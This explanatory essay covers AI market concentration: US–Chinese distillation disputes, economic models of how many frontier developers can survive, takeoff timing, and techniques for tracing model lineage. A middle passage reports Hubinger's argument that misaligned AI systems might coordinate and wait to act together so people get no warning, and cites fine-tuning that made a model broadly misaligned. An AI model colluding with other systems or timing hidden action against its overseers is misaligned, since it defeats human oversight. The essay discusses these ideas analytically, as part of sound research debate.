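
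Restrictions on closed models can lead companies to try open-weight ones. In the summer of 2026 Claude Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the American government tried to withhold it from everyone except American citizens. Hindustan Times reports that many companies responded by trying open-weight alternatives, which they could get from several suppliers or run themselves.

### The distillation dispute

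Distillation used to mean training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gave to each possible answer. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the word now also covers training on the teacher's written answers or reasoning, and using the teacher to grade the student's work. The student's developer never sees the teacher's weights.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot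 (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

The reported numbers of exchanges were much larger by September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives over 23 million for Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

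The accused firms have said little in reply. CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment in February, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) contains no response from them. DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations either. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. However, its claims about who sent the requests rest on technical records, and it says other companies saw some of the same activity.

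Companies outside China also distil their rivals' models. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that Musk said AI companies generally distil one another's models.

The American government has largely accepted the developers' account. In April the White House issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation, and a House committee advanced a bill that would allow sanctions. The government made its strongest statement in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six firms and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US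 frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but some of the dates don't fit. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 and R1 in mind, but the list can't be right as written.

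### How much distillation helps

Nobody has published a measurement of how much these campaigns improved the Chinese models. Anthropic claims that the firms' progress depends "in significant part" on American capabilities, and the three agencies claim that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, but neither gives a figure.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability was transferred. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 1 percent of a pretraining set of 30 trillion. That would be too little to replace pretraining but a huge amount for post-training, where researchers have had good results with as few as 1,000 examples. Most of the 151 million could be redundant, while a well-chosen 150,000 could matter a great deal.

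In July 2026 Sokhansanj pointed to DeepSeek as a reason for doubt, because Anthropic had attributed relatively few exchanges to it, yet its models were among China's best. The September figures weaken his argument as it applies to DeepSeek's future models, but not to those released before July, unless Anthropic had missed earlier activity.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare them on private benchmarks. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI investigate how much distillation contributes. No one has yet measured this, so distillation could account for most of the missing factor of 3 or 4 or very little of it.

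The evidence on how quickly capabilities spread is better. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so its outputs could have affected only the last stage of K3's training.

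Leaders can make distillation harder by verifying customers, looking for coordinated patterns of use, sharing what they find and hiding the model's full reasoning. The three agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. These defences can work. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, found its protections too difficult to get past and turned to an older Claude model. But the overall volume of distillation that Anthropic reported grew several-fold after February, even though the company had strengthened its defences. Some of that growth may reflect better detection.

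Developers can fully prevent distillation only by not selling access to their models, which would also mean giving up the revenue. Anthropic argues that export controls help because large-scale distillation still needs advanced chips. That is plausible for training on a large set of outputs, though training on a few thousand good examples wouldn't take many chips.

### Whether a follower can overtake the leader

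In the lag formula, a follower that gets advances without delay catches up with the leader when $m = R$ and overtakes it when $m$ is larger. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore need a tenfold advantage that the leader lacks. Copying can't easily provide one, because the leader already has whatever the follower copies. If the follower finds a better method itself and publishes it, the leader can use it too, with ten times the compute.

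When developers have similar compute, a much smaller advantage in efficiency is enough to catch up. If $R = 1.5$, methods that are 50 percent more efficient would close the gap. OpenAI and Google have repeatedly taken the lead from each other, as one would expect when neither has a large advantage in compute.

A follower that learns from several teachers can also get a higher average score than any of them. Suppose one teacher scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 and 80. A follower that reaches 95 percent of the better score in each subject gets 76 in both, which is above each teacher's average of 70 but below the better teacher's score in each subject. The three agencies claim that Chinese developers try to take the best capabilities from each American model.

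The student needs another source of improvement to surpass the best teacher in a subject. Reinforcement learning can provide one in mathematics and coding, because a program can check answers that no teacher has produced. The follower then has to do its own exploration, so the difference in compute between it and the leader matters again.

A pause by the leader would show how much a follower depends on it. If the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a four-month lag gets its whole extra factor from the leader's outputs, it would draw level about four months after the leader stopped improving. It would then have nothing left to copy, and its own effective compute wouldn't pass the leader's until about eleven months after the pause began. A follower whose extra factor came from its own better methods would keep improving and take the lead after about four months.

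## Modelling what concentrates development in few hands

Cheaper training and copying keep followers within months of the leaders, but they don't determine how many developers can afford to lead. Three mechanisms could keep that number small. Research and training may cost more than most developers can earn back. A leader may spend its revenue on more compute and so extend its lead. And AI systems may speed up the research that produces their successors, which would most help the developer with the best system.

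### Fixed costs

A developer pays a fixed cost for research and training, however many customers it has, and a further cost each time someone uses the model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also include a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each application.

To see how many firms such a market can hold, suppose that customers spend a total of $S$ a year whatever the price, and that each firm pays a fixed cost $F$ to take part. Each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given, which economists call Cournot competition. With $N$ identical firms, each gets $1/N$ of the revenue. Each also keeps only $1/N$ of its own revenue as profit before fixed costs, because margins get thinner as rivals enter. Firms therefore keep entering until

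$$\frac{S}{N^2} = F \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

If $S = 100$ and $F = 4$, the market holds five firms, and each earns 4, just enough to cover $F$. A sixth firm would cut each firm's earnings to 2.8. The market would have to quadruple to hold ten firms.

An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year. The market can support roughly 4.5 leaders if a quarter of that spending is a fixed cost that every leader has to match, or 2.2 if all of it is. The true fixed cost is uncertain because the spending estimate includes the cost of serving customers but excludes most staff costs.

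The formula also depends on how hard firms compete on price. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut each other until the price only covers running costs. A second firm that expected this wouldn't enter, because it could never earn back $F$. Low prices are therefore a reason to expect fewer developers later, even though they show that developers are competing now.

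### Why a larger market may not hold more developers

So far $F$ has been a given number. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton pointed out that firms in some industries choose $F$. They compete by spending on research or advertising, and a bigger market makes more spending worthwhile.

In Sutton's model, if one of the five firms makes its product 10 percent better, its share of sales rises from 20 to 26 percent and its profit before fixed costs rises from 4 to 6.7. It would therefore pay up to 2.7 for the improvement, or up to 27 in a market ten times as large. Its rivals face the same choice, so all five spend more and end up with equal shares again. The fixed cost $F$ therefore rises with the market size $S$.

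How many firms survive depends on how steeply costs rise with quality. Quality here means what customers will pay for, so a product of twice the quality can sell for twice the price. If doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by $2^\beta$, then setting each firm's best choice of quality against its break-even condition gives

$$N + \frac{1}{N} - 2 = \frac{\beta}{2}$$

In this model, the number of firms doesn't depend on the size of the market. If doubling quality means spending four times as much, the market supports between two and three firms, whether customers spend $10 billion or $10 trillion. If it means spending a hundred times as much, the market supports about five, because further improvement soon stops being worth the money.

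This makes one of the standard arguments for diffusion more precise. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, observe that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute, so newcomers can get close to the leaders for much less. If each doubling raised costs a thousandfold, Sutton's model would leave room for about seven firms. But customers may pay a large premium for a small advantage in performance, as some companies evidently do when they use Claude for tasks that would cost a small fraction as much with DeepSeek. The more common this is, the fewer developers the market will support.

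Spending has grown with the market. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Developers closer to the frontier also spend far more. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over roughly comparable periods.

Korinek and Vipra found it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster. In the simple free-entry model, if the market triples each year and the fixed cost quadruples, the number of firms falls by about 13 percent a year. At that rate, a market that supports five firms would still support nearly four after two years.

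### Natural monopoly and the copying objection

The most influential fixed-cost argument is that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of supplying a quantity $Q$, this means that however two firms divide the quantity between them,

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

A market with a fixed cost and a constant running cost always passes this test, because two firms pay the fixed cost twice. But more than one firm can still survive. The five firms in the example all break even, although they spend 20 between them on fixed costs and a single firm would have spent 4.

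In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of the research organisation RAND proposed a fuller set of criteria: a uniform product, economies of scale and scope, sunk costs (money a firm can't recover if it leaves) and network effects (a product becoming more valuable as more people use it). Frontier AI meets some of these criteria much better than others. A developer can't recover the money it spent on a failed training run, but developers' systems have kept distinct strengths, and Korinek and Vipra note that a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins.

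Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost is small compared with the market. They compare a training run of about $1 billion with perhaps $5 billion a year to run ChatGPT and over $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second firm's training run would raise the total cost of supply by only a sixth. However, the comparison leaves out most research costs. If each firm had to spend the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, adding a second firm would raise the total from $10 billion to $15 billion.

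Running costs may now be a larger share of total costs. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than earlier systems did. If running costs grow faster than research costs, duplicating research wastes a smaller share of total spending.

Goldstein and Salib object mainly that followers don't have to pay the full fixed cost. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that quickly, they argue, a rival could soon have built a second line for much less and undercut the first on fares. At that rate, though, a follower six months behind would still pay about $590 million to match a $1 billion training run, and the cost would take three years to fall to $44 million. Any further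 saving has to come from copying or from finding better methods.

Copying also limits how long a leader can charge high prices. An OECD quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. This helps customers and followers, but it may reduce the number of leaders. If followers match each new model halfway through the period in which it would have earned a premium, they roughly halve the market available to leaders. The free-entry model then supports about 30 percent fewer leaders. A market with many cheap followers and two or three expensive leaders could therefore be stable.

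The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj think concentration will also persist because a firm that copies a model still needs specialised infrastructure and capabilities, and incumbents can ration access to these. Corrigan makes a similar case about computing resources, data, models and distribution channels.

New companies have had mixed success in entering frontier AI development. xAI reached the top three on a widely used leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. But xAI's founder, Elon Musk, could raise far more money than most founders. The startups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai gave up much of their independence in deals with larger companies in 2024, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part.

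Forecasts of natural monopoly have a mixed record. Vipra and Korinek predicted a tendency towards it in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), when GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 despite rising costs. Yet Goldstein and Salib could name only four with a plausible claim to have built the world's best model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

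### Revenue that buys more compute

Fixed costs limit the number of leaders without favouring any one of them, but reinvestment could favour whoever is ahead. A better system attracts more customers, and its developer can spend the revenue on more compute to make the next system better still.

Let $x_t$ be the leader's compute divided by its rival's in year $t$. Suppose that an advantage of $x$ in compute gives an advantage of $x^k$ in revenue, and that both developers spend the same share of revenue on compute. Then

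$$x_{t+1} = x_t^{\,k}$$

If the leader starts with 20 percent more compute and $k = 2$, it has 44 percent more after one year, about twice as much after two and more than four times as much after three. If $k = 0.5$, its advantage shrinks to 10 percent after one year and 5 percent after two. The leader pulls away only if $k$ is greater than 1, which means that an advantage in compute brings a larger one in revenue.

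Investors can weaken the loop by lending to the trailing developer or buying its shares. In the first year of the example with $k = 2$, the leader earns 1.44 for every 1 its rival earns. If each also raises 2 from investors, the leader can spend 3.44 to its rival's 3, and its advantage in compute falls from 20 to 15 percent.

OpenAI and Anthropic provide the best recent test of the loop. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was well ahead in both revenue and compute, and a strong loop should have widened both gaps. Instead, Anthropic was earning more by autumn 2026, and its compute spending was growing faster. If each company's compute keeps growing in line with its spending, Anthropic will pass OpenAI in compute in the spring of 2027.

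That is strong evidence against a loop that rewards size alone, but there could still be a loop that rewards the better product. Anthropic may have won customers with better systems and then used their payments to buy compute. If so, its lead should last longer once it has more compute as well as more revenue. If OpenAI overtakes it again with less of both, the loop is probably weak.

One developer can also gain users without taking them from another. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* examines worldwide app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and there was little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another. A leader's success therefore didn't deprive its rivals of revenue. Business customers may behave differently, since a company with a fixed software budget has to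 choose among assistants.

A related argument is that a popular system collects more data from its users, so it improves faster. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania used this to argue that a small initial lead could become permanent. Goldstein and Salib think that reinforcement learning has made this effect less important, because progress now depends more on engineers building good practice environments than on what users type. Korinek and Vipra also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of each additional batch falls quickly enough.

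### Leaders that lost their lead

Large resources and a large market share have each failed to keep a leading AI developer ahead. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google looked like the natural winner in 2017, because its researchers had just invented the transformer and it had more money and computing infrastructure than any startup. OpenAI still overtook it. By the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, were receiving 69 percent of spending on generative AI, while Google received 7 percent. OpenAI then lost its technical lead within months.

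Turnover has been rapid since then. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. That count includes times when a developer replaced its own leading model, whereas Globaia's count of 12 covers only changes from one developer to another.

Together, the two counts suggest how many serious contenders there are, although they may not cover exactly the same period. If three developers were equally likely to set each new record, two thirds of the changes, or about 11 of the 17, would bring in a different developer. With four developers, it would be about 13. If one developer set 70 percent of the records and two others split the rest, it would be about 8. The observed 12 fits three or four evenly matched developers much better than a single dominant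 one.

A developer can also return to first place after a long time out of it. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026 with a score of 161, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The last Anthropic model to hold first place had been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. If the loop were strong, two years behind other developers should have put Anthropic out of contention. It probably stayed in contention in large part because investors were willing to keep funding it.

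First place changes often, but only within a small group, so this turnover doesn't mean that the top is easy to reach. Epoch AI finds that every model to set a record on its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The third mechanism is what Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". If AI systems do more of the research, the developer with the best system may improve fastest, and each improvement may speed up the next. This could give one developer a lead that neither revenue nor outside investment explains.

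In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether self-improving AI would favour a single project. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself could improve so quickly that one project would outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which spread through trade and copying, so any one project would depend on advances made elsewhere.

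*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes Hanson in a note as accepting that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could grow much faster than everything else combined. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about whether one project could get massively ahead, yet its table lists both as expecting AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate. A forecaster can therefore expect very fast progress without expecting a monoculture.

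In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the head start, the leading project completes its takeoff before the next project begins its own. If the takeoff is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time.

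Suppose that the second-placed developer is one month behind the leader and the best open-weight developer is six months behind. If takeoff lasts one week, the leader would finish before either of the others began. If it lasts three months, the second developer would begin two months before the leader finished, but the open-weight developer would begin three months after. If it lasts five years, all three would be in takeoff together for most of that time. Leads among closed American developers have recently ranged from zero to about three and a half months, so only a very short takeoff would reliably produce a single winner.

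Whether a takeoff is short depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier to reach. Let $T_n$ be the time a developer needs for its $n$th doubling in capability. If each doubling requires $h$ times as much research as the last but makes research $s$ times as fast, then

$$T_{n+1} = \frac{h}{s}\,T_n$$

When $h = s$, every doubling takes equally long. If that is 12 months, a leader three months ahead always has 1.19 times its follower's capability. When $s$ is twice $h$, the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, and the whole sequence would finish within two years. A leader three months ahead has twice its follower's capability after 21 months and nearly five times after a little over 23. The lead is three months throughout and looks harmless for most of the period. When $s$ is smaller than $h$, progress slows down and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks.

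There is good evidence that researchers use AI heavily, but that isn't enough to work out $s$. Google announced in 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of its new code. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't continue for long. The figure also measures only how much AI the researchers use, and a researcher could run a thousand times as many agents without making discoveries much faster.

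The capability record is more suggestive of a feedback loop. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 159 in late April 2026 to 174 by early December, a rate of about 24 points a year, up from an average of 14 since September 2024. A feedback loop would produce this kind of acceleration, but so could larger training runs. Epoch also refits the index as results arrive, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable, and seven months is too short to tell a lasting change from a cluster of good releases.

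The need to run experiments could slow the loop. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, and AI systems doing research would need chips for that work just as human researchers do. If half the time in a project goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, AI that made the coding instantaneous would only double the pace. But AI might also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, which would let the loop run faster.

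Hanson's point about sharing also applies here, because rivals can buy access to a leader's public models and use them for their own research. The leader's exclusive advantage therefore comes from the systems it hasn't released. When a developer holds a powerful model back for safety reasons, it slows the spread of dangerous capabilities but may also increase its own research advantage.

### A few leaders or only one

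The three mechanisms would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Weaker developers stop training leading systems, while the remaining leaders stay close together | Newcomers keep reaching the front as costs rise |
| Reinvestment | The developer with the most revenue gains compute share and holds first place for longer | First place keeps passing to developers with less revenue and compute |
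| AI-run research | The developer with the best internal system improves faster than its compute explains | Rivals speed up just as much, or more use of AI brings no faster progress |

They also differ in how easily they lead to a single developer. In the Cournot model, a second firm can break even as long as the fixed cost is no more than a quarter of the market. In a $200 billion market, two leaders could each spend up to $50 billion a year on research and training and still break even. Customers also support a second developer, since most companies that build on AI models already keep a backup provider. Fixed costs alone are therefore more likely to leave a few leaders than one, unless their products become so alike that price competition wipes out the margins.

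Reinvestment could reduce a few leading developers to one, but only if advantages compound and investors stop funding the developers that are behind. Neither had happened by late 2026. AI-run research could leave a single leader without either condition, and faster than customers or investors could respond, if the takeoff were shorter than the leader's lead over the next developer. A forecast of one developer therefore depends on either a much longer lead than any since GPT-4 or a takeoff that lasts weeks.

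## Tracing whether AI systems share a lineage

Several developers could stay at the frontier and still build closely related systems. In 2020 Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar, regardless of how many organisations built them or how quickly progress came. He was mainly interested in whether they would be equally well aligned, meaning equally likely to pursue what their developers intend.

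### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger argues that because training an advanced system takes far more compute than running it, a developer that has trained one can run a great many copies. He expects that fine-tuning a copy for a new job will usually be cheaper than training another system, and that most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the first system than to compete with it.

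Some will compete with the leader anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI. Hubinger expects them to copy the leader's method, because a failed training run is so expensive that it's safest to repeat what worked. Developers will also use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which will tend to have similar alignment. Less careful developers may eventually afford an equivalent of the first system, but by then much stronger systems will exist.

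He infers that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side. If the systems are misaligned, they could easily coordinate and wait for a good moment to act together, so people might never be warned by one acting too early. Much would then depend on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

One critic replied that systems would share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, and that alignment depends heavily on those data. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a task and doesn't change its goals. Another critic expected similar learning algorithms but different trained models, arguing that once an expensive training run had succeeded, someone else would pay for a second one, and that fine-tuning can turn a model into more or less a different model. Critics also doubted that similar systems would coordinate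 easily, since humans are built alike and often fail to cooperate, and even identical systems can conflict if each aims to gain something for itself.

Events since 2020 have partly matched what Hubinger expected. Most organisations buy or adapt someone else's model, and the leading developers use similar methods. But at least ten developers were training their own leading systems by late 2026. Fine-tuning can also change a model's alignment. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model became broadly misaligned after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code. One descendant of a well-aligned model can therefore become misaligned while others stay aligned, which weakens the inference that all systems will be aligned or misaligned together.

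A later argument for similarity comes from statistics. Suppose researchers train the same kind of model many times, with different samples of data and different random starting weights. The average squared error of its predictions has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Variance measures how widely the predictions of separately trained models scatter around their average. If the variance is $v$, the mean squared difference between two models' predictions is $2v$. Statisticians long expected variance to grow with model size. Experiments around 2020 found that in neural networks it rises, peaks and then falls, so very large networks trained in the same way should give nearly the same predictions. Neural networks also seem to favour simple solutions even before training, which would push separate runs towards the same solution.

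This argument supports the claim that a common recipe produces similar systems, even if they share no lineage. It is weaker for rival developers, who don't draw their data from the same pool. Some variance also remains in large networks, and nobody has established how much variance would make two systems differ in alignment.

### Degrees of relation

Two AI systems can be related more or less closely, and only some of these relations count as a shared lineage.

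| Relation | Example | Shared lineage? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Two cloud providers running one DeepSeek model | Yes |
| Weights adapted from the same base | Zephyr 7B Alpha and OpenChat 3.5, both built on Mistral 7B | Yes |
| One system trained on the other's outputs | xAI's models and OpenAI's, by Elon Musk's admission | Yes, but a weaker tie |
| Same recipe and data, separate weights | Research models that differ only in their random starting weights | No |
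| Same architecture only | Llama 2 and separately trained models that use its design | No |

Researchers often use a narrower definition that leaves out distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if its developer took another model's weights and trained, compressed or merged them. Suppose ten developers each pretrain a model, and nine then train theirs on the tenth's outputs. There are ten lineages if only weights count, but one if outputs count too. The broader definition is better for judging whether systems share weaknesses, because a distilled model's behaviour comes partly from the model whose outputs it was trained on. But it makes lineage much harder to establish.

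### Declared family trees

The easiest way to trace a model's ancestry is to read what its developer declared. On Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent and whether it is a fine-tuned version, a compressed copy, a merger of several models or an adapter (a small set of extra weights). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to build family trees for 1.86 million models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3 million parent–child links in a snapshot of the same size.

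The family tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. Of the base model's 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are compressed copies. A large family can therefore contain far fewer distinct systems than its size suggests.

Declared trees depend on developers naming a model's parent accurately. About a third of the models had no model card, the document in which developers often name the parent, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the tag out. The trees also can't cover closed models.

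Laufer and colleagues compared the text of models' descriptions, which covers details such as licences, languages and tasks. They found that the descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent's. This doesn't show that the models behave alike, since two models with nearly identical descriptions could still answer questions quite differently.

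### Tests on weights

When the weights are public, an investigator can check for shared lineage without having to trust the developer. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models started from independent random weights.

Each layer of a neural network has thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's outputs. If two developers train their models separately, there is no reason for the 17th unit in one model to resemble the 17th in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place, so the 17th unit in a fine-tuned model will usually still resemble the 17th in its parent.

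The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs fall in the same order. If a layer has $h$ units and $d_i$ is the difference in position between unit $i$ and its match, the rank correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

With four units, $r$ is 1 if they all match in order and 0.8 if the first two are swapped. For unrelated models, $r$ is close to 0. In a layer of 10,000 units, $r$ would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance, so even a weak similarity between related models is detectable.

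Zhu and colleagues tried several versions of the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was still clearly descended from Llama 2 even though its developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta had originally used.

Someone can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that lines up the units first and also works when the two models have different architectures. It can also trace parts of a model, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The probabilities it gives are no longer exact, although they were as expected on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

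Both tests show only whether two models are related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover the whole sequence of fine-tuning, but its five test trees have only seven or nine models each. Because Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher, their tests can't rule out that one model was trained on another's outputs.

### Trees inferred from outputs

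Closed models leave investigators with only the outputs to compare. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They give each model the opening words of many passages and record how often it continues with each possible token. If $P_1(t \mid c)$ is the probability that the first model continues context $c$ with token $t$, the similarity between two models is

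$$S = \frac{\sum_{c,t} P_1(t \mid c)\,P_2(t \mid c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{c,t} P_1(t \mid c)^2 \; \sum_{c,t} P_2(t \mid c)^2}}$$

Suppose one model continues "I" with "like" or "prefer", each half the time, and another continues it with "like" or "want", each half the time. On this context alone, their similarity $S$ is 0.5. The distance between two models is $-\ln S$, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree. Yax and colleagues found that 128 contexts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model, gave a good balance of accuracy and cost.

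The method was first tested on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was public. It recovered the correct tree from mathematical passages, while the tree it built from computer code had the right branches but the wrong root. On a larger set of 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped models by family.

But the method also mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which came from separate developers. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, so their similarity probably came from shared data rather than shared descent. Chat services also add hidden text to each prompt, so two models may not be completing the same passage. Yax and colleagues thought only 14 of the 45 closed models were free of this problem. They found some similarity between Mistral's chat models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that could reflect distillation,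 shared data or the hidden text.

Later work hasn't removed the ambiguity. The tree in *LLM DNA* (2025) generally follows the order in which models appeared and the succession from Llama 2 to Llama 3. But a company can make similar models in succession by reusing its data and methods, without reusing any weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that tests based on similar outputs are not always reliable. They are best for suggesting which models to investigate further.

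### From Llama to Qwen

The declared trees show that most new derivatives of open models now descend from one developer's releases. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Meta's Llama attracted more new derivatives than ever in the second half of 2024, after the release of Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025. In February 2026, 69 percent of new derivatives came from Qwen, 11 percent from Llama and about 10 percent from Google's Gemma. Those shares give an HHI of about 5,000, the same as if two developers each had half of the new derivatives.

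Downloads were also lopsided. People downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times that February, more than twice the combined total for eight other leading developers of open models. Qwen's lead was smaller among scientists. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Qwen made up about half of the open-weight choices in 2026 papers that used a single model family, while Llama made up about a fifth.

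This is the best evidence for the monoculture account, but "Qwen" is a brand that covers many releases and sizes, some of which may have separate weights and therefore separate lineages. The leading family can also change quickly. Llama lost its lead in little more than a year. A forecaster should therefore be more confident that one family will dominate new adaptations in 2028 than that the family will be Qwen.

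### Whether frontier developers train from scratch

The family trees don't include the systems that matter most for the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can't test them. Outsiders could test the models that Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek release, but nobody seems to have published such a test of their current flagships.

The clearest known case is Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model that Zhu and colleagues confirmed was descended from Meta's Llama 2-70B. Mistral now trains its own leading models, so a company that builds on another's weights can later become independent. The case also shows that a company able to train its own models may still use another's weights as a shortcut for some of them.

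The leading closed developers probably train from scratch, since no rival has published weights as good as theirs. If their models are linked, it is more likely through training on model outputs or shared data. Outsiders can't check the data. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI, and closed developers are unlikely to disclose more.

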